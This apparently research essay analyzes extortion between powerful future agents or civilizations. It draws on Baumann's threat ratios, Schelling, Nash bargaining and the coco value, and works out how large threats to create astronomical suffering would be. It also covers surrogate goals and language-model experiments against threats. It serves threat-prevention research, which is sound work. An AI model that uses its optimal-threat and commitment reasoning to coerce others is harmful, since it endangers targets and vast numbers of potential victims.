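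Some moral views don't fit the formula. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a bounded view, the value of good things approaches a ceiling, so beyond some point more happiness adds almost nothing. If the view adds up bad things separately and sets no limit on them, their total keeps growing after the goods have reached their ceiling. Executed threats could then make the future negative overall, even if bads started out with no extra weight. If the view instead combines goods and bads before applying the ceiling, and doesn't weigh bads heavily, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is still likely despite a small amount of threat execution.

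### How much suffering should weigh

Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, giving the two equal weight. Sotala and Gloor explain that classical utilitarians may regard 10²⁰ happy lives as exactly as good as 10²⁰ miserable ones are bad. On this view, spending 1 percent of resources on carrying out a threat is a tragedy, but it leaves most of the future's value intact.

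Many people feel that the worst suffering is worse than the greatest happiness is good. Carl Shulman offers an evolutionary explanation in his 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it, so evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. Engineered minds need not share that imbalance. Shulman sees no problem with the idea of much more intense pleasures that would make up for great pains. If he is right, people have this feeling because they have known only a limited range of pleasures.

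The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* denies that equally intense happiness and suffering must have equal moral weight. If enough happiness could always make up for suffering, it would in principle be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others, which most people find hard to accept. The reply also argues that the absence of pleasure harms nobody unless someone exists who wants it, whereas suffering is a problem for the one who suffers. Finally, it disputes that evolution has biased people in only one direction, since a strong drive to survive may also lead them to overestimate how much the good things in life can compensate for the bad.

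The argument about missing pleasures relies on the idea that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that philosophers have found it remarkably difficult to turn this idea into an acceptable theory of value. The appeal to evolution provides a reason to distrust intuitions about extreme suffering, but it doesn't establish the correct weight to give such suffering instead. Humans have experienced neither the best nor the worst states that technology might make possible, so wider experience could change their minds in either direction.

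MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, tries to allow for this disagreement by taking uncertainty between moral views into account. He estimates in draft work that bads should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as goods. If everything else goes perfectly, carrying out the threat with 1 percent of resources would then lower the future's value by 5 to 11 percentage points. Some people, at the far end of the debate, believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering. On their view, no finite weight on bads is high enough, and any share of resources that produced such suffering would outweigh the good in the rest of the future.

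### Whether suffering costs less to produce

The weight *w* in the formula combines how much a given amount of suffering matters compared with the same amount of happiness, and how much of each a coercer or a benefactor could produce with the same resources. If suffering mattered 10 times as much as happiness and took a tenth of the resources to produce, *w* would be 100. So someone with fairly moderate views on both points could arrive at the heaviest weight in the table. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that some bads might take far fewer resources to create than any goods that could compensate for them, but they don't estimate the difference.

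Shulman's essay introduced the terms hedonium and dolorium, which the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry defines as the arrangements of the universe's resources that produce the most pleasure and the most pain. Shulman asks how many units of each a given amount of energy could produce, and by default he expects the two numbers to be equal, "by symmetry". This is a natural starting point when nobody knows how either would work, but it is hardly evidence. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that the essay doesn't justify assuming this symmetry.

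Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. To answer that, someone would have to define a unit of fear and say when it equals a unit of pride, and nobody has done this for pleasure and pain either. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a subject can notice. Knutsson thinks a machine could score highly on this measure without seeming to suffer especially severely. He also points out that Shulman compares only the energy used to run the machines. Even if finished machines used energy equally well, one kind might be cheaper or easier to design and build.

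People also disagree about what makes a life good, which is another reason to suspect a difference. Someone who values only pleasure might expect producing it to take about as many resources as producing pain. Someone who also values knowledge, freedom and close relationships has to secure all of these at once, while the absence of any one of them can spoil a life. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly argues that, among accidental outcomes, fewer arrangements of matter amount to something people would value highly than to serious suffering. This doesn't settle how many resources a civilization would need to create the best lives deliberately.

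If Shulman's symmetry holds, it gives some reason for optimism about the overall balance of pleasure and suffering. Sotala and Gloor take him to argue that even a slight tendency toward benevolence could lead civilizations to create more optimized pleasure than optimized suffering, which would make net suffering unlikely. But they add that the ability to produce suffering so efficiently could also be used to extort anyone who cares about preventing it, which makes astronomical suffering more likely.

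## The smallest threat that forces a concession

A coercer that can do a lot of harm with few resources still has to decide how much harm to threaten. Premise 2 of the skeptics' argument is that it will choose the effective threat that uses the fewest resources, and premise 3 is that this threat will take only a small share of what it has. The first reply is that coercers have to match their threats to what they demand, since no sensible target gives up something valuable to avoid a trivial harm. Simple arithmetic shows that both sides can be right, because the threatened harm has to be at least as large as the demand, but the share of resources needed to inflict it can still be tiny.

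### Baumann's three ratios

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann compares the possible gains and losses from a threat using the threat ratio, *t*, and two other ratios, *r*₁ and *r*₂.

| Ratio | What it compares | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | The coercer's gain from a concession, divided by its loss from execution | $1,000 ÷ $500 = 2 |
| *r*₂ | The target's loss from conceding, divided by the further loss it would suffer from execution | $1,000 ÷ $9,000 ≈ 0.11 |
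| *t* | The harm execution does to the target, divided by its cost to the coercer | $10,000 ÷ $500 = 20 |

Bob's further loss is $9,000 because he has $9,000 left if he pays and nothing if Alice presses the button. Extortion is more attractive when *r*₁ and *t* are high and *r*₂ is low. Baumann's rule of thumb is that it works well only if *r*₁ and *t* are above 1 and *r*₂ is below 1, and he thinks one unfavorable ratio is enough to make it infeasible. In his Cold War example, a nuclear strike would have hurt either superpower far more than handing over some money. But neither could sensibly demand money by threatening a strike, because it had so much to lose from retaliation that *r*₁ was very small.

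The first two ratios are easier to interpret as probabilities. *r*₂ determines how credible the threat has to be. When *r*₂ is 0.11, Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that Alice will carry out the threat is above 10 percent. If Alice demanded $9,000, *r*₂ would be 9, and he should pay only if he put the chance above 90 percent. If she demanded $10, *r*₂ would be 0.001, and a chance of one in a thousand would be enough.

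*r*₁ determines how confident the coercer must be that the target will concede. When *r*₁ is 2, Alice gains on average from using her automatic device if the chance of concession is above one third. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, *r*₁ would be 0.2, and the chance would have to be above 83 percent. When either ratio is exactly 1, the break-even chance is 50 percent, so Baumann's rule of thumb means that neither side should need more than a 50 percent chance.

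Alice can't improve all three ratios by threatening greater harm. If she doubles both the harm and the resources needed to inflict it, *t* stays the same and *r*₂ falls, which helps her, but *r*₁ halves, which hurts her. This trade-off is why Baumann says coercers wouldn't necessarily choose enormous threats.

### How much harm is enough

Let *p* now stand for the threat's credibility, *h* for the harm that execution would do to the target, and *d* for the demand. Refusing costs the target *p* × *h* on average and conceding costs it *d*, so it concedes only if

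*p* × *h* > *d*.

Baumann derives this condition in *Surrogate goals and private information* for a target that doesn't know whether the coercer would benefit from carrying out the threat. If the target knew that the coercer would lose by carrying it out and hadn't committed to doing so, *p* would be zero, and a larger threat wouldn't force a concession.

Rearranging the condition gives the smallest harm that works, which is anything above *d* ÷ *p*. To find what this costs the coercer, divide it by the threat ratio. Dividing again by the coercer's total resources, *R*, gives the smallest execution share that can force a concession:

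*d* ÷ (*p* × *t* × *R*).

Suppose Alice's button has a dial that lets her destroy any amount of Bob's money, and she pays $1 for every $20 she destroys. She still demands $1,000. The table shows the break-even points, which her threat has to exceed slightly.

| Credibility | Harm needed | Cost to Alice | Share of her wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $50 | 0.5% |
| 50% | $2,000 | $100 | 1% |
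| 25% | $4,000 | $200 | 2% |
| 10% | $10,000 | $500 | 5% |

Alice needs only a tenth of the original button's power if Bob is certain that she will follow through, and all of it if he puts the chance at 10 percent. Below 10 percent, no setting of the dial would persuade him, because he doesn't have enough money to lose. She would then have to lower her demand or threaten something else.

In the first row, Bob would lose almost as much by refusing as by paying, so *r*₂ would be very large and the threat would fail Baumann's rule of thumb. To bring *r*₂ below 1, Alice would have to threaten Bob with a loss of more than twice her demand. Baumann's rule therefore includes a margin for doubt, while the formula gives the smallest threat that would work at a given level of credibility.

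A coercer can also try to raise its credibility. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, calls this the threatener's central problem, because a threat is somewhat implausible when carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. He lists four main solutions: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one would lose by backing down, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. The first two resemble commitments an AI system might make. If they work perfectly, they halve the harm Alice would need at 50 percent credibility. Better commitments could therefore lead coercers to make more but smaller threats.

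A coercer that can't make itself more credible may have to threaten greater harm, but this can backfire. A larger threat takes more resources to carry out, so the target may be less likely to believe it. If Alice doubles the harm from $2,000 to $4,000 and her credibility falls from 50 to 20 percent, Bob's expected loss from refusing falls from $1,000 to $800. Baumann says credibility clearly depends on the payoffs, but he leaves open exactly how.

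### A demand for a tenth of a civilization

Consider two civilizations with equal resources. One, the coercer, has a threat ratio of 100 and demands 10 percent of the other's resources. If the target is certain that the coercer will follow through, the threatened harm must be at least as bad, by the target's values, as losing a tenth of its resources. Causing that much harm takes 0.1 percent of the coercer's resources.

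| Threat ratio | Credibility | Execution share | Harm, compared with the target's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.002% | 20% |

Raising the threat ratio from 100 to 10,000 cuts the share by a factor of 100 but leaves the last column unchanged, because the harm needed is *d* ÷ *p*, which depends on neither the threat ratio nor the coercer's wealth. A more efficient or richer coercer would spend a smaller share of its resources but would have to threaten the same amount of harm, as judged by the target. This is the main strength of the reply that coercers match the size of their threats to the stakes. The reply doesn't refute premise 3 in this example, but it shows that a small share of the coercer's resources need not mean a small harm.

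The threat ratio also connects these figures to *w*, the amount of good needed to make up for the harm done by an equal quantity of resources. Suppose both civilizations could achieve equally much with the same resources, and the target would otherwise put its own to the best possible use. Then *t* equals *w* if the coercer threatens to use some of its resources to create suffering. In the example, the coercer spends 0.1 percent of its resources, or 0.05 percent of what the two civilizations own together. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the harm lowers the value of their future by 5 percentage points, as much as losing a tenth of the target's half of the resources would.

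If the target gave happiness and suffering equal weight, and both took the same resources to produce, *t* would be only 1. The coercer would then have to be ready to spend 10 percent of its resources to gain 10 percent, even with perfect credibility. At 50 percent credibility, it would have to risk twice what it could gain. Such a coercer would probably look for something else to threaten. Threatening suffering is attractive mainly when the target gives suffering extra weight or when suffering takes unusually few resources to produce.

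These two reasons for a high threat ratio affect the number of victims differently. Suppose that each civilization controls one star, which by Bostrom's estimate could support 10²⁵ minds. With a threat ratio of 100, the threat would take 0.1 percent of the coercer's resources, enough to support 10²² minds, or 100 billion for every human ever born. If the ratio rose to 10,000 because the target cared 100 times as much about each victim, 10²⁰ minds would be enough. If it rose because the coercer could support 100 times as many minds on the same resources, the threat would still need 10²² minds but would take only a hundredth of the resources.

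The number of victims would fall to the number of humans who have ever lived only if the target cared so much about each one that the threat ratio reached 10 trillion. The ratio would presumably be much lower for most targets that care about suffering. For two civilizations of this size, a coercer demanding a tenth of the target's resources would therefore need a threat that would easily meet the absolute standard if carried out, at least on a simple count of human-like minds.

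### Choosing more than the minimum

Premise 2 also requires the coercer to choose the smallest threat that works. The coercer might have reasons to threaten more, even if a larger threat would not win a better bargain.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. Someone who promises too much therefore has to give more than was needed, while an oversized threat is "likely to be superfluous rather than costly". If Alice were certain that Bob would pay, she could make her threat as large as she liked without spending anything to carry it out.

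Alice has a reason to keep her threat small because it might fail. Schelling models a threatener who can choose the probability of carrying out a fixed punishment. He assumes that the threat may fail for reasons unrelated to its size, such as the target never hearing it or having unusual preferences. A larger threat then succeeds no more often but costs more when it fails, so the best choice is barely above the minimum needed to force a concession. Alice's minimum is a 10 percent chance of pressing the original button. If one in five targets will refuse whatever she threatens, threatening to press the button for certain would earn her $700 on average, compared with $790 for threatening a chance slightly above 10 percent.

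This supports premise 2, but it also shows how smaller threats can make extortion more common. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, threatening to press it for certain would lose her $200 on average, while threatening to press it with a probability just above 10 percent would earn her about $700. She probably wouldn't make the threat if she could only threaten the whole punishment, but scaling it down makes it worth trying. In Schelling's model, a small chance of a large punishment works like the certainty of a small one, though the target still suffers the full punishment if it is carried out.

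Schelling recognizes that his result depends on failures being unrelated to the threat's size. In his example, a sufficient risk of punishment will deter burglars who steal for money, but no available punishment will deter those who steal for fun. If people instead differ by degrees in how hard they are to deter, larger threats succeed more often.

Suppose Alice's device is real and always works, but Bob can't inspect it. His estimate of its credibility could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and Alice considers every value equally likely.

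| Harm threatened | Chance that Bob refuses | Cost if he refuses | Average cost of execution | Alice's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 50% | $100 | $50 | $450 |
| $4,000 | 25% | $200 | $50 | $700 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $500 | $50 | $850 |

A larger threat costs more to carry out but fails less often, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. Alice spends $50 on average whatever the size of her threat, but she gets more concessions with a larger one, so she should make the largest threat she can. The average harm to Bob also stays the same, at $1,000, but if she does carry out the largest threat, it ruins him. If half of the people like Bob would never pay, she does best by threatening about $4,500 of harm, which is still more than four times her demand.

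The best size for a threat depends on why targets refuse. The coercer should stay near the minimum if most refusals come from people whom no threat would move, but go well above it if most come from doubt about the threat. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists the choice between big and small threats as an open question. Schelling's model formalizes one simple case, but it doesn't establish which kind of refusal a superintelligent coercer would expect.

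The risk of accidents gives the coercer another reason to keep the threat small. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. To make the threat believable, he has to start driving dangerously, so they may crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply. If the risk of carrying out a threat by accident rises in proportion to the threat's size, the best threat is again just above the minimum needed to force a concession.

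### When conceding or threatening costs more

The demand in the formula is everything the target would lose by conceding, which may be much more than the coercer would gain. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann notes that giving in to one threat can invite others. Suppose three other people will each extort $1,000 from Bob if he pays Alice $1,000. Conceding then costs him $4,000, so even with full credibility Alice has to threaten at least $4,000 of harm. Carrying out that threat would cost her $200 instead of $50, and she would still gain only $1,000 from his concession. Bob's concern for his reputation makes him harder to extort, but anyone who still tries needs a larger threat.

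Competition between coercers might also make threats larger. Baumann considers a "threat auction", in which several coercers threaten the same target and each tries to outbid the others. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some may carry out their threats. He tentatively doubts that this would work well for the coercers, because a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

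Fixed costs, such as the cost of preparing a threat, can also increase the size of the threat and the demand, as Baumann suggested. Suppose Alice must spend $300 to build her device, whatever its setting, and one in five targets will refuse whatever she threatens. Even with the smallest threat that works on everyone else, she loses money on average unless she demands more than about $380. The fixed cost therefore makes small demands unprofitable, and larger demands need larger threats.

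The equipment a coercer has can also limit which threats it can make. Schelling compares a threat to set off tear gas with a threat to explode a grenade. If tear gas would be enough and costs less to buy, the threatener should choose it, but if grenades cost less, the threatener has an incentive to choose them instead. A superintelligent coercer might already have the means to do enormous harm but need to build something new to make a more limited threat. The coercer spends resources on equipment even if the target concedes, so the execution share doesn't include them.

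### Counterthreats

If Bob is certain to use his counterthreat, carrying out the original threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500 and Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000. The threat ratio falls from 20 to 4.4 and *r*₁ from 2 to 0.4, while *r*₂ hardly changes. Alice now needs a more than 71 percent chance of a concession to come out ahead on average, up from 33 percent.

If she goes ahead anyway and Bob refuses, together they lose $13,500 instead of $10,500. Baumann warns that readiness to use counterthreats may escalate a conflict and lead to especially bad outcomes for both parties. A potential target that prepares counterthreats may also appear to be preparing threats of its own. Still, he expects committing to retaliate to be easier, at least psychologically, than committing to extort.

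How Bob retaliates also affects how much Alice would threaten to destroy. Suppose she can use the dial again, but he will destroy $2,000 of her money however little of his she destroys. The smallest threat that works if Bob is certain she will follow through now costs her $2,050 to carry out, and the largest costs $2,500, so she has little reason to keep the threat small. If he instead destroys 20 cents of her money for every dollar he loses, the smallest threat costs her $250. Proportionate retaliation gives her a reason for restraint because it makes a small threat much more attractive than all-or-nothing retaliation does.

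Criminal law works like a counterthreat from the rest of society. Baumann thinks punishing extortion works reasonably well today because most people are averse to risk. But in the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious that powerful groups with different values would all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented the most destructive threats, or that such a system would last.

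### What the target cares about

The formula measures harm by the target's values, so a large harm involves suffering only if the target cares about suffering. A surrogate goal can separate harm from suffering. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, by Baumann, gives the example of an agent with a strong aversion to a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. If the agent refused a demand and the coercer made the sphere, the harm would be severe by the agent's altered values, but nobody would suffer. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to do something similar with language models. They built 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with a harmless one that would use the same amount of the coercer's resources. The two most successful approaches, one of which retrained the model, made it respond to both kinds of threat in much the same way.

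If the agent minds only whether Baumann's sphere exists, a coercer that wants to make a larger threat might also threaten something the agent originally cared about. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as an aversion that grows with the size of the sphere. The coercer could then make a larger threat by threatening to create a bigger sphere.

If a target does care about other beings, threatening to cause suffering may be more effective than threatening to take away something good. In a footnote to the full Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider threats to destroy something the target values or to withhold a benefit the coercer could easily provide. They find these threats less concerning because a coercer can generally gain more leverage with the same resources by threatening to cause harm. They add that people today usually have much less legal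 recourse against someone who threatens not to do a large amount of good.

One likely reason for the difference in leverage is that losing something good can't be worse than the thing was worth. Bob has only $10,000 to lose, so if he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Alice will carry out her threat, refusing costs him at most $500 on average, and no threat to his money can make it worth paying her $1,000. If she could do something he minded as much as losing $30,000, refusing would cost him the equivalent of $1,500 on average, and he should pay. The harm from threats to create suffering may have no upper limit, so they can work even when the target thinks they are unlikely to be carried out.

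A threat of very little suffering could make some targets concede. Suppose a target believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering. If it would lose only happiness by conceding, a threat to inflict such suffering on one victim could be enough. The target would consider this harm overwhelming, though it would be far below astronomical in scale. But if conceding would take away resources the target was using to prevent such suffering elsewhere, the coercer would have to threaten more suffering than those resources could have prevented.

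A small demand also needs only a small threat. If her threat is fully credible, Alice can win $10 by threatening just over $10 of harm, which would cost her about 50 cents. But a demand for a tiny share of a civilization's resources can be large in absolute terms. If one of the two star-sized civilizations demanded a millionth of the other's resources, with a threat ratio of 100, the smallest threat would still involve 10¹⁷ minds, a million for every human ever born. The skeptics' conclusion is safest for demands that are small in absolute terms, whatever the size of the civilizations.

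A target may also lose little by meeting a demand for many resources. Suppose its values have a ceiling and half of its resources are enough to get it almost there. Handing over a tenth would hardly matter to it, so the coercer would need to threaten very little. This would not hold for a target that values resources linearly, since it would mind losing each unit equally.

Values can also have a floor. Baumann mentions a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to reduce the size of threats by cutting off an AI system's utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes, below a certain level. Anything worse than the cutoff would seem no worse to the system than the cutoff, so a coercer would gain no extra leverage by threatening it. If Bob's values had a floor equivalent to losing $10,000 and he thought a threat had a 5 percent chance of being carried out, nobody could extort more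 than $500 from him, whatever they threatened.

However, the floor has to be below anything that might plausibly happen by accident, or the system would have no reason to keep a disaster from getting worse once it reached the floor. That leaves room for a coercer to threaten something worse than any plausible accident. Moorhouse and MacAskill's discussion of bounded moral views suggests how much harm a floor might still allow. They consider a view that adds up goods and bads separately and limits each total, with the limit on bads at least as far from zero as the limit on goods. If executed threats took up even a small but meaningful fraction of future resources, they think society would probably reach both limits, leaving a future with no positive value overall.

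## When a larger threat wins a better bargain

So far Alice has decided to demand $1,000 and then looked for a threat big enough to get it. Premise 2 of the skeptics' argument, that a coercer chooses whichever effective threat uses the fewest resources, makes good sense in that case but less sense if the amount is negotiable, because a larger threat may then win a larger concession. The mathematician John Nash modeled this kind of bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), and his model is the strongest theoretical case against premise 2.

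### Nash's two stages

Each side first commits independently to a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree. The two sides then bargain. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, explain that the two threats together determine the disagreement point, which is what each side would get if talks failed and both carried out their threats.

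The result is simplest when utility is transferable, meaning the two sides can pay each other in something both value linearly, as Alice and Bob can with money. Let *M* be the total they share if they agree, and *v*A and *v*B what each would have at the disagreement point.

1. By agreeing, the two sides together save *M* − *v*A − *v*B.
2. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of their two gains over the disagreement point as large as possible. Since the gains add up to a fixed amount, their product is largest when they are equal (5 × 5 is more than 4 × 6). Each side therefore gains half of what they save.
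3. A ends up with *v*A + (*M* − *v*A − *v*B) ÷ 2, which simplifies to (*M* + *v*A − *v*B) ÷ 2.

In an earlier version of the paper, Nash (1950) describes two ways to derive his solution. One starts from axioms, which are general properties any solution should have, and the other treats the negotiation as a game.

The threats don't affect *M*, so in the first stage A wants *v*A − *v*B to be as large as possible, and B wants it as small as possible. A gains by committing to a threat that would hurt A, provided it would hurt B more. Alice and Bob share $20,000 if they agree. The table shows what happens when Alice can choose how much of her button's power to threaten to use and Bob has no threat.

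| Harm threatened | *v*A | *v*B | Alice's settlement | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,950 | $9,000 | $10,475 | $475 |
| $5,000 | $9,750 | $5,000 | $12,375 | $2,375 |
| $10,000 | $9,500 | $0 | $14,750 | $4,750 |

With the full button, Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. With a button one tenth the size, she gains only a tenth as much. Each dollar she commits to spending on carrying out the threat would cost Bob $20, so it raises her settlement by half the difference, or $9.50. With a threat ratio of *t*, the increase is (*t* − 1) ÷ 2. Alice gains by adding another dollar to her threat as long as that dollar would cost Bob more than a dollar. She should therefore commit everything she can, although a much smaller threat would have won her something.

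Alice can demand more by threatening more, even without Nash's equal split. If she could dictate terms and Bob were certain she would follow through, she could demand almost $10,000 with the full button and almost $1,000 with the small one.

### How far a threat can grow

Alice can't usefully commit more than $500, or 5 percent of her wealth, to destroying Bob's money, but a threat to create suffering may have no such limit. Suppose each dollar she spends can create suffering that Bob minds as much as losing $20. If she committed all $10,000, the formula would give her a settlement of $105,000.

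That is impossible, because together they own only $20,000. The formula assumes that Bob can always pay more, but Alice wins all his money once she has committed about $1,053. A larger threat would gain her nothing more unless Bob had something else to offer, such as his future income. So there is still a limit, set by what the target can pay rather than by what the coercer can threaten.

If two agents have equal resources, one with a threat ratio of *t* would have to commit a share of 2 ÷ (*t* − 1) to win everything the other owns. That share is about 2 percent for a ratio of 100 and 0.02 percent for a ratio of 10,000. A skeptic might reasonably call both shares small, so Nash's model weakens premise 2 more than premise 3. But the harm would still be enormous. If the coercer controlled one star, 2 percent of its resources could support 2 × 10²³ minds by Bostrom's estimate, or 2 trillion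 for every human ever born.

The target can make threats too. If Bob commits to using his own button in return, Alice's settlement falls from $14,750 to $14,250. His counterthreat protects him much less here than it did when Alice was unsure whether he would pay, because the two sides always agree in Nash's model. Alice never suffers the retaliation and only gets slightly worse terms.

Counterthreats can also make threats much larger. Suppose each civilization cares about suffering and can threaten the other with it at a ratio of 100. Only the difference between their commitments then affects the settlement, and each additional 1 percent that one side commits shifts it by about half a civilization's resources. If the coercer commits 2 percent, the target can cancel the effect by also committing 2 percent, which gives the coercer a reason to commit 4 percent. Neither side has a reason to stop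 until both have committed everything.

They then agree to keep what they started with, as if nobody had made a threat. But if there were even a 1 percent chance that the talks would fail, each side's expected loss would be slightly greater than the value it places on everything it owns. Both would be better off without threats, yet neither would gain by scaling back alone. This arms race requires both sides to be vulnerable. If the coercer doesn't care about suffering, the target has to threaten something else, such as the coercer's property, and it can do only limited harm that way.

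### The coco value

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major theories of bargaining and arbitration with variable threats give Nash's solution when two players have full information and can transfer utility. These include theories by John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten.

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) call this answer the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive, because it comes from splitting a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. They illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If both vendors choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

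Left to themselves, both vendors go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first had the beach to herself and the second went to the airport. In the cooperative part of the game, they split this total equally, so each gets $340. In the competitive part, each tries to maximize half the difference between their earnings, so one vendor's gain is the other's loss. With both at the beach, half the difference is $100 in the first vendor's favor. Adding the two parts gives her $440 and the second vendor $240. To reach this split, she pays him $160 of the $600 she earns at the beach in return for his staying away.

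The cooperative part gives Alice and Bob $10,000 each. In the competitive part, Alice does best by pressing the button, which would leave her $9,500 ahead of Bob. All of her gain comes from this part and equals half of that lead, or $4,750. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) extends this kind of solution to any number of players, who may have private information, and still accounts for their ability to threaten one another.

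Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only solution with five properties. It maximizes the players' total payoff. A player who does better than the other in every outcome gets the larger value. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value. Adding an option that is only a random mix of existing ones doesn't change either player's value. Gaining an option never makes a player worse off.

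These properties may be attractive in an arbiter's decision, but they don't show that a coercer and its target would reach the same result on their own. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the solution requires binding agreements with side payments and risk-neutral players. They add that no solution concept suits every situation.

### Binding threats and failed talks

Nash's result also depends on commitment, since Bob has no reason to pay $4,750 if Alice can change her mind after the talks fail. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, analyzed a version without commitment and got different results. They could reproduce Nash's only by adding assumptions, which they take to be implicit in the standard analysis.

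A long relationship can partly replace formal commitment. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two players interact over many rounds while they bargain, and each has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed rule. A rational player can gain by pretending to be stubborn. She can guarantee herself almost all of her Nash payoff by demanding her Nash share in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out the threat that Nash's model recommends until the other side concedes. Since both players can secure nearly their full shares, they can lose little while they wait, at least when stubborn types are very rare.

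Abreu and Pearce's result relies on enforceable contracts. Without them, many divisions can last, because each side's behavior depends on what it expects to happen later. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, they write that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original setting. The repeated-game setting fits powerful systems that deal with each other for a long time better than a single threat like Alice's.

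Nobody carries out a threat in Nash's model, because Bob gives in once Alice commits to a ruinous one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe immediate, efficient agreement as typical of simple bargaining models with complete information. Nash's model therefore explains why a coercer would prepare a large threat, but explaining why the coercer would carry it out requires private information or another of the causes of conflict.

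A large threat can be wise even when it might fail. Suppose one negotiation in five fails whatever Alice threatens, and her device then goes off. The full button still earns her $3,700 on average, compared with $370 for the small one. Schelling reached the opposite conclusion from a similar assumption because his threatener wanted a fixed concession. When the concession grows in proportion to the threat, Alice should choose the full button unless more than about 90 percent of negotiations fail.

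Alice has a better reason for restraint if larger threats fail more often, for instance because Bob finds them harder to believe. Suppose the chance that a threat fails equals the share of the button's power she threatens to use, so a threat to use half of it fails half the time. Alice then does best by threatening to use about 45 percent of its power, which is less than in Nash's model. She earns about $1,070 on average, but in 45 percent of cases the talks fail, she carries out the threat and Bob loses roughly $4,500.

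### Threats that leave something to chance

A target may not believe that a coercer would deliberately do something ruinous to both of them. Schelling describes a kind of threat that avoids this problem. The coercer starts a process that neither side fully controls, so that disaster may follow whether or not anyone wants it. A coercer who says "I may act", by contrast, ordinarily admits to still having the choice, and the target can guess that the coercer will choose not to.

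Schelling's main example is the Cold War. The Soviet Union might have doubted that the United States would choose all-out war in response to a minor act of aggression. It had much less reason to doubt that a crisis, or limited fighting in Europe, would make all-out war more likely to start through a false alarm, a panicked decision or a misunderstanding. Schelling compares the forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each more likely than the last to set off a general war. A crisis that ended peacefully would hardly discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

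Leaving execution to chance also protects the threatener from its own mistakes. If it threatens certain war and the other side can't or won't stop, it must either fight or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty risk of war instead, it will probably avoid both. But if the other side keeps going in each of 14 such crises, a war is more likely than not.

In Nash's model too, a small chance of a large harm has the same effect on the settlement as a certain small harm. Alice gets the same settlement by threatening a 10 percent chance of pressing the full button as by threatening to press a button that does a tenth of the harm. The two threats differ only in what happens if the talks fail.

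The table applies this to two civilizations with one star each and a threat ratio of 100. Only the coercer makes a threat.

| Chance of execution if talks fail | Execution share if it happens | Expected share if talks fail | Part of the target's resources won | Minds harmed if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2% | 2% | 99% | 2 × 10²³ |
| 1 in 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 5% | 2 × 10²³ |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 2% | 99% | 4 × 10²⁴ |

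A coercer that keeps the same threat but carries it out only one time in twenty does less harm on average and wins less. To win as much as before, it has to make the threat twenty times as large. It still spends 2 percent of its resources on average, but it spends 40 percent when it carries out the threat.

### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

*Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, introduces the coco value and looks for a better alternative. In one post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that the coco value rewards people for inventing worse ways to hurt each other. If one side finds a costless action that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value awards the first side $500 for not using it.

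Diffractor traces this to the property that gaining an option never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well because the other driver has to swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the other driver can demand that she take her turn at swerving, so the extra option hurts her. Similarly, Bob might pay a lot to stop a machine that was going to ruin him by accident, but that doesn't mean he should pay the same to a person who could leave him alone.

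Diffractor therefore suggests that the disagreement point should consist of the actions each side would want to take if the talks failed. Alice wouldn't want to press the button, so she and Bob would each keep $10,000. The hot-dog vendors' settlement wouldn't change, because each of them would go to the beach if the talks failed. The rule distinguishes ordinary competitive pressure from harm that someone threatens only to get paid.

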